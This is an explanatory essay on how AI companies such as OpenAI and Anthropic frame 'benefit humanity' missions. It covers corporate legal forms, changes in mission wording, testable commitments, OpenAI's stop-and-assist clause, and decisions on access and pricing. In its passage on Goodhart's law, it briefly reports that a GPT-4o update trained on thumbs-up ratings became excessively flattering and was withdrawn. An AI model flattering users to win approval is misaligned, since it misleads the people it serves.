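# Putting "benefit humanity" missions to the test: how AI companies decide on access, protection, payment and release

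## What AI companies promise humanity, and in what legal form

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems say they exist to benefit humanity. A company's mission, as the term is used here, is the purpose it states for itself, in its founding papers or elsewhere. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gives its mission on its web page *Our structure* as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, commits to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly and "for the long-term benefit of humanity" in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, states its mission as "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" on web pages such as *Finding humour in AI*.

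How binding a mission statement is depends first on where the company put it. Anthropic's is in its certificate of incorporation, the document that founders file with a state to create a corporation and that its directors must obey. OpenAI's is in two certificates, one for a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and one for the for-profit company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. In October 2025 OpenAI accepted terms from the attorneys general of California and Delaware (the restructuring agreements). One of these agreements, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), requires both organisations to have an identical mission. The company cannot amend the mission in its certificate without the nonprofit's written approval, and the nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before approving. A certificate is therefore strong, but people with the right votes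 can still rewrite it.

Google DeepMind's sentence has no such legal basis, and Google can reword its website at any time. An earlier example is the motto "Don't Be Evil", which Google featured in its prospectus when it went public in 2004, as Ortutay (2026) recalls in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. The motto was not legally binding, and critics have since accused the company of abandoning it.

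The OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, is more binding than a statement on the company's website but less binding than a duty in its certificate. In it, OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and states, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." The restructuring agreements oblige the for-profit company to publish the Charter and use its principles in carrying out the mission, but the company's certificate does not include the Charter. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign group critical of the restructuring, argues that the Charter's best-known promise (to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that gets close to AGI first, and help it instead) does not legally bind the company. The attorneys general could still go to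 court over the agreements, though they would be enforcing only a promise to use some principles. According to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, the principles OpenAI issued in April 2026 contain fewer "we will" and "we commit" statements than the Charter and more suggestions to the industry at large.

### How the wording changed

American charities must describe their mission on a yearly return to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. The description carries some legal weight, because the IRS can use it to judge whether an organisation is keeping to its mission and still deserves its tax exemption (Willison, 2026). *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, by the software developer Simon Willison, collects the descriptions from OpenAI's nine returns for 2016 through 2024, which contain six different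 versions.

| Tax year | OpenAI's description of its mission |
|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Advance "digital intelligence" for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help the world build safe AI; spread the benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible; share plans openly |
| 2018–2019 | OpenAI drops the part about openly sharing its plans and capabilities |
| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity" |
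| 2021 | "Digital intelligence" becomes "general-purpose artificial intelligence"; OpenAI will now develop and deploy safe AI itself |
| 2022–2023 | AI that "benefits humanity" becomes AI that "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | A single sentence: to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

Most commentary has focused on the removal of the word "safely". Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed it was missing while reading the return for 2024, according to his article reprinted in Claims Journal (2026). Some reporting exaggerated the change. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote that every earlier return had included the word, but the texts she reproduces include it only from 2022 (earlier ones refer to "safe AI technology"). The short sentence also wasn't new, since it matches the one in the 2018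 Charter, where OpenAI went on to promise that it would try to build "safe and beneficial AGI". Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal".

In the 2024 version, OpenAI cut not only an adverb but also the phrase about financial return and the aim of spreading benefits widely and evenly. These last two cuts make it harder to hold the company to its mission. Chasing returns or keeping the benefits for a few would have visibly conflicted with the old wording, while the new sentence is compatible with almost any business plan.

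Ebrahim is only partly right to worry that the two OpenAI boards will be hard to hold accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the nonprofit's mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI. Under the restructuring agreements, the for-profit company's directors may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. Safety therefore has legal protection at OpenAI, but that protection comes from a clause about how directors decide, and the mission statement they must follow contains no safety standard.

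Anthropic has changed its wording once. It is not a charity and files no such returns, but Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who follows the AI companies, obtained its certificates from the state of Delaware, and Willison (2026) compared them. In 2021 Anthropic undertook to develop advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later version up to 2024 says "long term benefit of humanity", as does the share filing of 2026. The change removed three areas in which somebody could look for improvement and added a time horizon, which allows the company to defend present drawbacks by pointing to distant gains. This makes the promise harder to check in any given year, though a long horizon may well be right for a technology whose largest effects lie ahead.

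### Whom the directors must serve

A corporation acts through its board of directors, which chooses and oversees its managers. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully in someone else's interest, or for a stated purpose, rather than for themselves. The organisation's legal form determines whose interest or which purpose directors must serve, and who can go to court if they neglect it.

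In an ordinary company, such as Google's parent Alphabet, directors answer to the stockholders because, as Anthropic wrote in the post that introduced its own governance, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. The rest of humanity has no say in such a company and no right to sue it for neglecting their interests. Lawyers disagree about how far directors may choose to favour customers or the public, but the means of holding directors to account all push them towards the stockholders' financial interest. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated this to Ortutay with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk's offer was so far above what the directors' advisers thought the company was worth that, in Gadinis's view, refusing it would have breached the directors' fiduciary duties, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate.

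A public benefit corporation (PBC) is also a for-profit company with stockholders, but its directors have to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in its certificate. If Twitter had been a PBC, its directors could have considered who the buyer was as well as how much he was paying. The form mainly gives directors latitude. The duty to balance doesn't specify how much weight each interest gets, so a board that considers the public and then sides with its stockholders has arguably met its legal duty.

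Anthropic concedes that PBC status does not make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders". Not For Private Gain drew the same conclusion about the structure OpenAI first proposed, under which only shareholders would have had recourse if the company had grossly disregarded its mission. The public cannot sue a PBC for failing to benefit humanity. A stockholder may be able to, but few stockholders want their company to earn less for the public's sake. There is also little experience with PBCs of this size, since those that went public earlier, among them the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI.

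A charity, in American law usually a nonprofit corporation, has no stockholders. OpenAI's founders declared in its 2015 certificate that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person", as quoted in The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*. Under the California memorandum, the nonprofit's directors owe their duties to the organisation, its mission and its public beneficiaries. Those beneficiaries do not ordinarily sue for themselves, and the state attorney general represents them. The Delaware Department of Justice identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". This legal form comes closer than the others to giving humanity a lawyer, though that lawyer is an elected state official with many other duties.

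OpenAI combines a charity with a public benefit corporation (PBC), so the Charter's sentence about a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity is roughly true of the charity's board but mostly untrue of the PBC's. Before the restructuring was final, Not For Private Gain warned that a PBC's directors have no primary duty to a charitable mission unless the certificate of incorporation adds one. The attorneys general obtained such an addition for safety and security. On prices, products or lobbying, OpenAI's PBC directors balance interests as the directors of any other PBC do. The two boards have almost entirely the same members, who must take yearly training on the duties they owe in each role.

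People injured by a company's product can sue under general law, whatever legal form the company's promise to humanity takes. Several plaintiffs have sued OpenAI for negligence and wrongful death. Their claims are based on the injury, so they would be much the same if OpenAI had never promised to benefit humanity.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic reached their present form

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, that capped investors' earnings and would pass any profit above the cap to the nonprofit. By September 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, was planning to end the nonprofit's control, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Late that year investors put in $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless OpenAI restructured. In December 2024 OpenAI announced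 a plan for a public benefit corporation (PBC) to run the business while the nonprofit pursued charitable projects in fields such as health care and education. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed for a different arrangement, and in 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge. Under the structure completed on 28 October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI Group PBC, appoints its directors and can halt a release through its Safety and Security Committee. Microsoft holds roughly 27%, employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%, and investors' earnings are no longer capped. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, had sued to undo the conversion, but a judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after a jury found that he had filed too late, according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI took a first step towards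 a stock market listing in June 2026, but Altman said in September that the company had delayed the listing.

Anthropic has never been a charity, but its first certificate of incorporation, from 2021, already contains a public benefit purpose. Its leaders thought the public benefit corporation (PBC) form insufficient by itself and added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and elect some of the directors. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration for a share sale. It filed the registration publicly on 26 October, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), and a separate private placement raised another $26 billion. Outside investors cannot vote the mission away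 by themselves, because the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, but they can sell their shares. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that the share price will react when the company makes a safety decision that is bad for its earnings. The company's roughly 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its stock. On the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would bend to "neither business nor political pressure".

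### Four decisions the missions leave open

Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told Ortutay that the real test of such a promise comes if public benefit becomes costly. Companies face that cost in four decisions: who gets access to their systems, who is protected from the risks, who pays and who shares the gains, and when a system is safe enough to release.

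A company can claim to serve humanity by giving as many people as possible access to a powerful model, or by restricting it to a few vetted users because some of the others would do harm with it. OpenAI's old wording about wide and even distribution favoured broad access, but its present wording favours neither approach.

Protection raises a different problem, because humanity can benefit overall while some people are harmed. A chatbot that helps hundreds of millions of adults and harms a much smaller number of teenagers may still benefit humanity on balance. The California memorandum needs its separate paragraph on risks to "teens and others" because that priority cannot be derived from the mission.

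The missions contain even less about money. A promise of benefit doesn't determine what a subscription should cost, how much profit stockholders may keep, or whether a company owes anything to a person whose job its systems take over.

On release, Amodei wrote in September 2026 that not building the technology "deprives humanity of benefits" or leaves it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast is "reckless". Both concerns are about what is good for humanity, so a director who wants to ship a model this week and a colleague who wants two more months of testing can each cite the mission in good faith. The board will need some other reason to choose between them.

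## Turning a broad promise into tests a company can fail

A board that finds two opposite decisions equally faithful to its mission needs more specific guidance, which it can get by breaking the mission into testable commitments. A testable commitment is a promise that states who must do what, for whom and by when, how to measure the result, who checks it, and what happens if the company fails. Writing one takes seven steps, and their order matters because a company can't choose a measure of benefit before deciding whose benefit to measure.

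In June 2026, OpenAI published *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), which gave the company three aims. One of them, to "Give everyone on Earth a personal AGI", is a good test case.

1. Name the beneficiaries. "Everyone on Earth" is clear enough, but it takes in babies, prisoners and the inhabitants of countries where OpenAI offers no service. The company presumably means fewer people than that, and would have to specify which.
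2. Name the comparison. People are better or worse off only relative to some alternative. A villager with no doctor nearby may gain a great deal from a personal AGI. A translator who receives one, and loses her clients because they have one too, may be worse off than she is today.
3. Choose the measure and the date. OpenAI could count accounts, hours of use or changes in users' incomes, and would get three different results. The post contains no date for this goal and no minimum amount of computing power per person, so a minute of use a year might count.
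4. Write the decision rule, which tells the company what to do with the measurement. If free access falls short in poor countries, for instance, the rule might require OpenAI to expand it there before launching another paid product.
5. Name the decider. At OpenAI this could be the chief executive, the board of the for-profit company or the board of the Foundation, and the two boards owe their duties to different people.
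6. Name the checker, who must be able to see the figures and should not depend on the decider for a job or a contract.
7. Fix the consequence of failure in advance. It might be a public explanation, a smaller bonus for executives, a halted launch or a claim in court.

OpenAI could turn its promise into a test it can fail. For example, it could commit that by the end of 2028, any adult in a country where it sells subscriptions will have an hour a day of free access to a model no more than a year older than the best one on sale. The for-profit company's board would be responsible for meeting this target, an outside auditor would test the service every quarter from thirty countries, and OpenAI would launch no new paid tier while it missed the target. These numbers are invented and may well be bad ones, but anyone could check in January 2029 whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

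A date alone doesn't make an aim testable. Altman and Pachocki do name a month for another of the three aims, an automated AI researcher. Their "internal belief" is that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research. Because they say "may" and don't specify the fraction, almost any outcome would be consistent with the sentence. It is also a forecast, so OpenAI would break no promise if it turned out wrong.

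### Four meanings of "benefits all"

The decision rule is the hardest step for a company that has promised to benefit all of humanity, because "benefits all" has at least four meanings, which can require different decisions.

The most permissive reading of the promise lets a company add up everyone's gains, subtract everyone's losses and pick the option with the largest total. Utilitarian philosophers defend this standard, and governments use a version of it, measured in money, when they compare the costs and benefits of a new road. The promise could also mean that nobody ends up worse off. Economists call a change that helps somebody and hurts nobody a Pareto improvement. Read literally, "benefits all" is stricter, because every person has to gain something. A company could instead choose whichever option leaves the worst-off people in the best position. This rule is associated with the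 philosopher John Rawls, who meant it for the basic institutions of a society, not for product launches.

Suppose a new model affects 300 people in three groups of 100. Professionals use it at work, casual users ask it occasional questions, and third parties don't use it but receive more convincing fraudulent messages from people who do. All 300 start equally well off. The company can release the model openly or limit it to vetted customers, which keeps it away from the fraudsters but also from many professionals. The table gives each person's gain or loss in points, compared with no release. The last column shows an open release followed by a transfer of 4 points per person from the professionals to the third parties.

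| | Open release | Limited release | Open release with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each professional | +10 | +4 | +6 |
| Each casual user | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Each third party | −3 | 0 | +1 |
| Total for all 300 | 800 | 500 | 800 |
| Largest total? | Yes | No | Yes (equal) |
| Nobody worse off? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone gains? | No | No | Yes |
| Best for the worst-off? | No | Only if payment is impossible | Yes |

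Without payment, open release produces the largest total benefit but fails the other three tests. Limited release harms nobody, but it doesn't benefit everyone, because the third parties get nothing from it. A company that chose limited release could call itself careful, but it would still fall short of its mission if the mission is read literally.

The payment changes the result without changing the technology. If professionals transfer *t* points per head to third parties, professionals keep 10 − *t* and third parties end up with *t* − 3, so everyone gains if *t* is between 3 and 10. If *t* is also below 6, professionals do better than under limited release. At 4 points, nobody in the example has a reason to prefer limited release, because professionals get 6 instead of 4, third parties get 1 instead of 0, and casual users get the same. Whether an open release fits the mission can therefore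 depend on who pays whom, which companies usually treat as separate from safety.

The people harmed must actually be paid. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed counting a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do. Open release passes that test even if the losers are paid nothing. A company that defends a harmful product by pointing to its much larger benefits is relying on something like this test, but that defense does nothing for the people who receive the fraudulent messages.

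Payment also has to be reasonably efficient. If lawyers and administrators take half of what the professionals pay, each professional must give up 8 points for each third party to receive 4. Everyone still gains (+2, +1 and +1), but the total drops to 400, which is less than the 500 from limited release. Some harms can't be fixed by payment at all. Money can replace a stolen deposit, but it can't compensate someone who has died or reach victims nobody can identify, and no company could cover the damage from an engineered pandemic. For harms like these, a company has to prevent the loss or admit that it is trading some people's lives against other people's gains.

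Everything in the table also depends on comparing release with no release. Companies often prefer to compare it with a case in which a less careful rival releases the same thing anyway. If a rival is about to do so, the third parties will lose 3 points whatever the company does, so the company's own open release harms nobody. But the professionals would also have got their 10 points from the rival, so the release benefits nobody either. The argument from rivals is legitimate, and sometimes correct, provided the company measures benefits and harms against the same alternative.

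Real populations don't divide neatly into three groups. If the professionals were nurses in a poor country and the third parties were comfortable savers, the rule of putting the worst-off first could favour open release even without payment. No product has ever benefited every person alive, so a company that applied the literal reading to each decision could release nothing. Applying it to groups, and to a series of decisions over some years, is more reasonable because people who lose from one release can gain from another. That works only if the same people don't lose every time, so someone has to keep records of who gains and who loses.

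### OpenAI's principles of 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI published five principles to guide its work towards the mission: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) explains each in a few paragraphs. In June OpenAI (2026) restated them as the guide to its policy work with governments.

The post contains more than one meaning of "benefits all". Under universal prosperity, OpenAI wants a future in which "everyone can have an excellent life", which suggests that every person gains. Under empowerment, Altman believes that AI will be "hugely beneficial on the whole", which is a claim about the total. In the example above, open release without payment meets the second meaning but not the first. Altman doesn't rank the two, so OpenAI could cite whichever one supported the release it preferred.

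The comparison is almost as loose. Altman closes with a commitment to help "make the future better than the past", which is an easy standard to meet because life has been improving in many respects for a long time. Altman and Pachocki note in their essay on electricity and AI that average lifespans had grown by about 23 years by the end of the twentieth century. A company that measures itself against the past can take credit for progress that would have happened without it.

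Most of the other steps are missing too. Altman wants key decisions about AI to follow democratic processes and to be "not just made by AI labs", but he doesn't say which decisions OpenAI would hand over or to whom. He attributes purchases that "look weird", such as huge amounts of computing power for a company with relatively little revenue, to a belief in the principle of universal prosperity. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes in its headline that the principles double as a justification for OpenAI's business decisions. That criticism is fair here, because Altman uses the principle to explain what OpenAI was already doing and never mentions a purchase it would rule out.

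Two sentences come much closer to being tests. Altman promises that OpenAI will minimise harm by "erring on the side of caution" when it is unsure, and will loosen its restrictions as evidence accumulates. This decision rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to loosen a restriction. An outsider could list the restrictions OpenAI has loosened and ask what evidence it had each time. To make the rule testable, OpenAI would only have to publish that evidence before each change and let someone independent examine it.

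The other promise that OpenAI can break is in its principle of adaptability, where it promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". If it drops or reverses a principle without saying so, anyone who kept a copy can prove it. The principle also reserves OpenAI's right to change course, as The Decoder notes. Altman gives the example of a future period in which OpenAI would "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", but he sets no limit on how much and doesn't say who would decide. Still, this may be the most useful of the five principles for a company in a fast-moving field, because it commits OpenAI to explaining its changes of mind.

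### The promise to stop competing

The OpenAI Charter of 2018 contains a much more specific promise. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, the company commits "to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. OpenAI's stated concern is that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

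This promise covers four of the seven steps, more than any of the 2026 principles: a beneficiary (humanity), an alternative (a race), a measure (a probability with a time limit) and a rule (stop and assist). OpenAI did not say who decides, who checks or what happens if it breaks the promise. It also left much of the wording undefined.

The probability is the most precise part of the trigger, but nobody can observe it. A project with the same chance of success each year would need about 29% a year to have an even chance over two years. Reasonable forecasters could put the two-year figure at 45% or 55%, so OpenAI's obligation would depend on whose forecast it used. The rival knows most about its own progress, but may exaggerate it to investors or hide it from competitors. OpenAI has a commercial reason to prefer the lower estimate. Even if it accepted the higher estimate, it could argue that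 the case was unusual, because the Charter calls this trigger only "typical".

The Charter's definition of AGI leaves a similar gap, because "economically valuable work" could be measured by tasks, hours or wages, and could include or exclude physical labour. A system that outperformed nearly all office workers but couldn't do physical work such as plumbing might be AGI by one measure and not by another. OpenAI would also have to judge whether its competitor's values were good enough, at the time when it had the most to lose from deciding that they were.

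The words "before we do" suit a race in which another project is clearly first and OpenAI is clearly second. If OpenAI and a rival are level, each with a 60% chance of reaching AGI within two years, OpenAI can deny that the rival is ahead and keep competing. Yet the promise was supposed to reduce the danger of a close race. OpenAI also didn't specify what it would do if several careful rivals qualified at once.

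The promised actions are also open to interpretation. To "stop competing" could mean that OpenAI ends the training of its most advanced models, or that it takes ChatGPT off the market. To "assist" could mean lending researchers, handing over computing power or sharing safety methods. These options differ by many billions of dollars, so it matters who decides and what they may consider. The for-profit company's directors are barred from considering stockholders' financial interests only in safety and security decisions, and Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI has not publicly described which decisions count. The directors can cite stockholders' losses as a reason not to step aside for a rival if that is an ordinary business decision, but not if it is a safety or security decision.

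The nonprofit also has money at stake. It will receive additional shares if the for-profit company's stock rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would be unlikely if the company stopped competing. Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 that this arrangement gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed where caution might serve the public better.

Antitrust law is a further obstacle. A company acting alone can generally leave a market, but competitors risk a lawsuit under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, if they agree that one of them will leave. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI down. They built their complaint from public statements, including one in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would need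 an antitrust waiver and another in which Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs may well lose, but OpenAI's "case-by-case agreements" would still be safer with the government's permission. A company that was serious about the promise would ask for that permission well before needing it.

### Does OpenAI still stand by it?

The clause still applies on paper. It was in the Charter on OpenAI's website in June 2026, and the restructuring agreements still cover the Charter, though in slightly different terms. The California Attorney General's memorandum says only that the company "will use" the Charter's principles, while Delaware's version, as summarised by Delaware News (2025), makes using them part of the commitment to the mission. It is easy to check whether OpenAI has published the Charter, but much harder to establish whether it is using the principles. A lawyer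 in the Delaware attorney general's office told Not For Private Gain that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got", so at least one of the two offices took it seriously.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) presented the Charter's clause on stepping aside and the cap on investors' returns as two ways the company had aligned its incentives with a good outcome. The cap is now gone, and the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 contain no promise to step aside. They neither mention the Charter nor withdraw anything in it, so Euronews (2026) went too far in reporting that OpenAI "will no longer" do so. In the new principles, OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". That could mean everyone pausing together, whereas under the Charter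 OpenAI would give way.

Altman kept to the newer idea through the autumn. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that in September he told Fortune the industry needed to put egos and competition aside on safety, and hinted at a coordinated plan. In October, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, he presented employees with three proposals for developing AI safely. The details here come second-hand from The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026). One proposal was an international inspectorate, and another was to merge the leading laboratories' research in a single consortium. In the third, one company would overpower all the others, which Altman called "terrible". The consortium would come close to what the Charter promises, but Altman reportedly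 preferred the inspectorate and told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors.

On 30 November the company went further in one respect when it proposed limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may become relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that safeguards would have to be in place before each step up. Altman and his co-author Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes that sentence and their demand that every leading laboratory make the same commitment. Altman and Brockman also credit competition in the post with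 driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

A reasonable argument for this change is that if OpenAI gave way to a single rival, that rival might end up with more power than anyone should have, and a shared limit avoids this. But a shared limit is also easier to promise, because it requires nothing of OpenAI until its competitors accept it, whereas OpenAI could carry out much of the Charter's clause alone. OpenAI remains formally committed to stop and assist but has shown little sign of preparing to do so. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked the company to confirm the commitment in its first annual report on the mission and describe what it had done to make the commitment workable. It would be enough for OpenAI to say who estimates the probability, how often, and what it would stop doing first.

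### The case for a broad mission

One objection to writing tests into a mission is that it has to last for decades, and the people who write it can't foresee the decisions it will govern. In 2019 OpenAI hesitated to release the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of GPT-2, a text generator tiny by present standards. Altman now calls that worry "misplaced". If OpenAI had written a ban on releasing such models into its certificate of incorporation, the ban would soon have been absurd, and removing it would have required lawyers and votes. OpenAI did better on publishing research in its Charter. It committed to sharing research and warned in the same sentence that safety concerns would reduce the sharing later.

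Directors also need room for judgement. If the stop-and-assist clause applied automatically, it could force OpenAI to hand its work to a rival that only looked careful, or that became reckless a month later. Lawmakers seem to have had similar reasons for letting companies largely measure their own public benefit. Under Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations, directors set the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, and report on both to stockholders at least every two years. They don't have to use an outside standard or auditor unless the company's certificate or bylaws require one, which gives them flexibility but also lets them assess their own decisions.

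The strongest reason for caution is that people game measures. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how this happened in English hospitals, which had to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of meeting the target, so the patients waited just as long. AI companies face a version of this problem when they train chatbots on users' approval, an obvious measure of benefit to users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The company concluded that a training signal it had added, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had helped weaken the signal that kept flattery in check.

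Goodhart's point is a reason to choose measures carefully, but a much weaker reason to have none. B Lab, a nonprofit that certifies companies for their social and environmental conduct, used to require a total of 80 points on a long assessment, so a company could make up for treating its workers poorly with good marks for the environment. In 2025 it introduced standards with minimum requirements in each of seven areas. This is the same change as replacing the goal of the largest total benefit with a rule that no one be left worse off, and it makes one common form of gaming harder. Using several measures also helps, as does letting someone outside the company choose some of them.

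The objection from unforeseen situations is limited, because a promise can guide a decision only if it rules something out. If a director can't name a realistic action that would breach the mission, it plays no part in her choice, however sincerely she believes in it. "Benefits all of humanity" does rule out selling a model to someone who has announced a plan to start an epidemic, but nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic is proposing such a sale. The disputes that reach a board are about questions such as whether to test a model for two more months or how much to charge for a subscription, and the mission rules out neither side's position.

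Both arguments can be right because they concern different documents. A certificate of incorporation is hard to change, so a broad purpose belongs there. Specific commitments, with dates, numbers and a named checker, belong in policies that the company can revise. Where nobody can predict the right outcome, the company can commit to a procedure instead, specifying who decides, on what evidence, and how soon it publishes its reasons. A company could still revise a commitment just as it becomes inconvenient. OpenAI's promise to explain when and why its principles change partly guards against this, but the explanation can come after the change. A stricter rule would require the company to announce each change before the next decision it affects, and require the checker to judge any decision already under way by the old version.

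## Deciding who gets access

Access is a good place to start writing specific policies because it leaves records that people can check, such as prices, accounts, applications and refusals. AI companies decide who gets access through five separate choices: what a system costs, where it is sold, how much each person may use, which users must pass a check, and in what form the company supplies the model. A company can be generous on price and strict on vetting, so "broad access" can describe very different policies.

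### Price

More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, and anyone it serves can start for free. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* says free users have unlimited everyday text chats, subject to safeguards against abuse, and separate limits on images, file uploads, voice and data analysis.

Free ChatGPT users wait only about a month for a new generation of models, but they never get its best model. When OpenAI brought GPT-6 to all of ChatGPT in October 2026, people on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest subscription, got GPT-6 Luna, while those on more expensive plans got GPT-6 Sol, according to News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026). Paying customers had received the first GPT-6 models a month earlier. In the previous generation, Luna was the smallest model, and free accounts had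 a single reasoning mode, while subscribers could choose how long the model should think, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026).

There is a good case for this under OpenAI's mission. A small model is cheap to run, so the company can offer it to far more people than it could afford to serve with its best model, and most everyday questions don't need the best model. But this disadvantages people with a hard problem and no money, such as a tenant fighting an eviction without a lawyer. A Go subscription wouldn't help her much because it mainly buys more use of the same model, according to TechRepublic's *What Is Free on ChatGPT in 2026?*.

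OpenAI presents advertising as a way to pay for the free service. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion at the end of August, when ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. That is about a dollar per user per year, compared with the $96 a year that an American on the Go plan pays, so subscribers, business customers and investors must still have been covering most of the cost. Advertising may come to matter more, since OpenAI had extended it to 89 countries by October. But it also gives the company a reason to look after the users advertisers most want to reach, few of whom are poor.

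Subscription prices vary less between countries than incomes do. OpenAI's Go plan costs $8 a month in the United States, and OpenAI first tried it in India at 399 rupees, or about $4.40, as Willison noted. Average income in India is roughly a thirtieth of the American figure at market exchange rates, so the plan takes a much larger share of income there, even at the lower price.

### Place

OpenAI and Anthropic sell in most of the world but not in China or Russia. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms from countries it doesn't serve, arguing that governments there could force such companies to share data or help intelligence services. If a ban like this prevents enough harm, it can be justified by the total benefit to humanity, but it can't satisfy a literal promise to benefit everyone because it excludes more than a billion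 people, most of whom have had no say in what their governments do.

People may also have permission to use a service but be unable to use it. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) observed in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that popular chatbots were already available in most countries by early 2025, but people still need a device and a reliable internet connection. Microsoft estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the Global South. Six months earlier, the figures were 22.9% and 13.1%, so the gap had grown from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points.

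The gap is wider still for some products. Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025 compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of working-age people. Singapore's share of use was 4.6 times its share of people, India's 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. Claude is especially popular with programmers, so these ratios probably exaggerate the inequality in AI use as a whole. The same month, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's user numbers were growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. A wide gap can persist despite that growth, because fast growth from a small base may add fewer users per thousand people than slow growth from a large one. To show that it was spreading benefits evenly, a company would have to publish the share of people using its service in each country, along with the growth rate.

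### Amount

Every answer takes computing power, so a company that runs short has to turn somebody away. It can raise prices, make people wait, or put some uses ahead of others. OpenAI's free plan mostly makes people wait: users who reach their limit for images or data analysis must come back later or pay. Waiting treats rich and poor alike, but it can delay a nurse's emergency as long as a student's homework. Higher prices direct computing power to whoever will pay the most, so a hedge fund can outbid a hospital even when the fund's work does far less good. Putting some uses first could avoid both problems, but the company would have to judge what its customers' work is worth.

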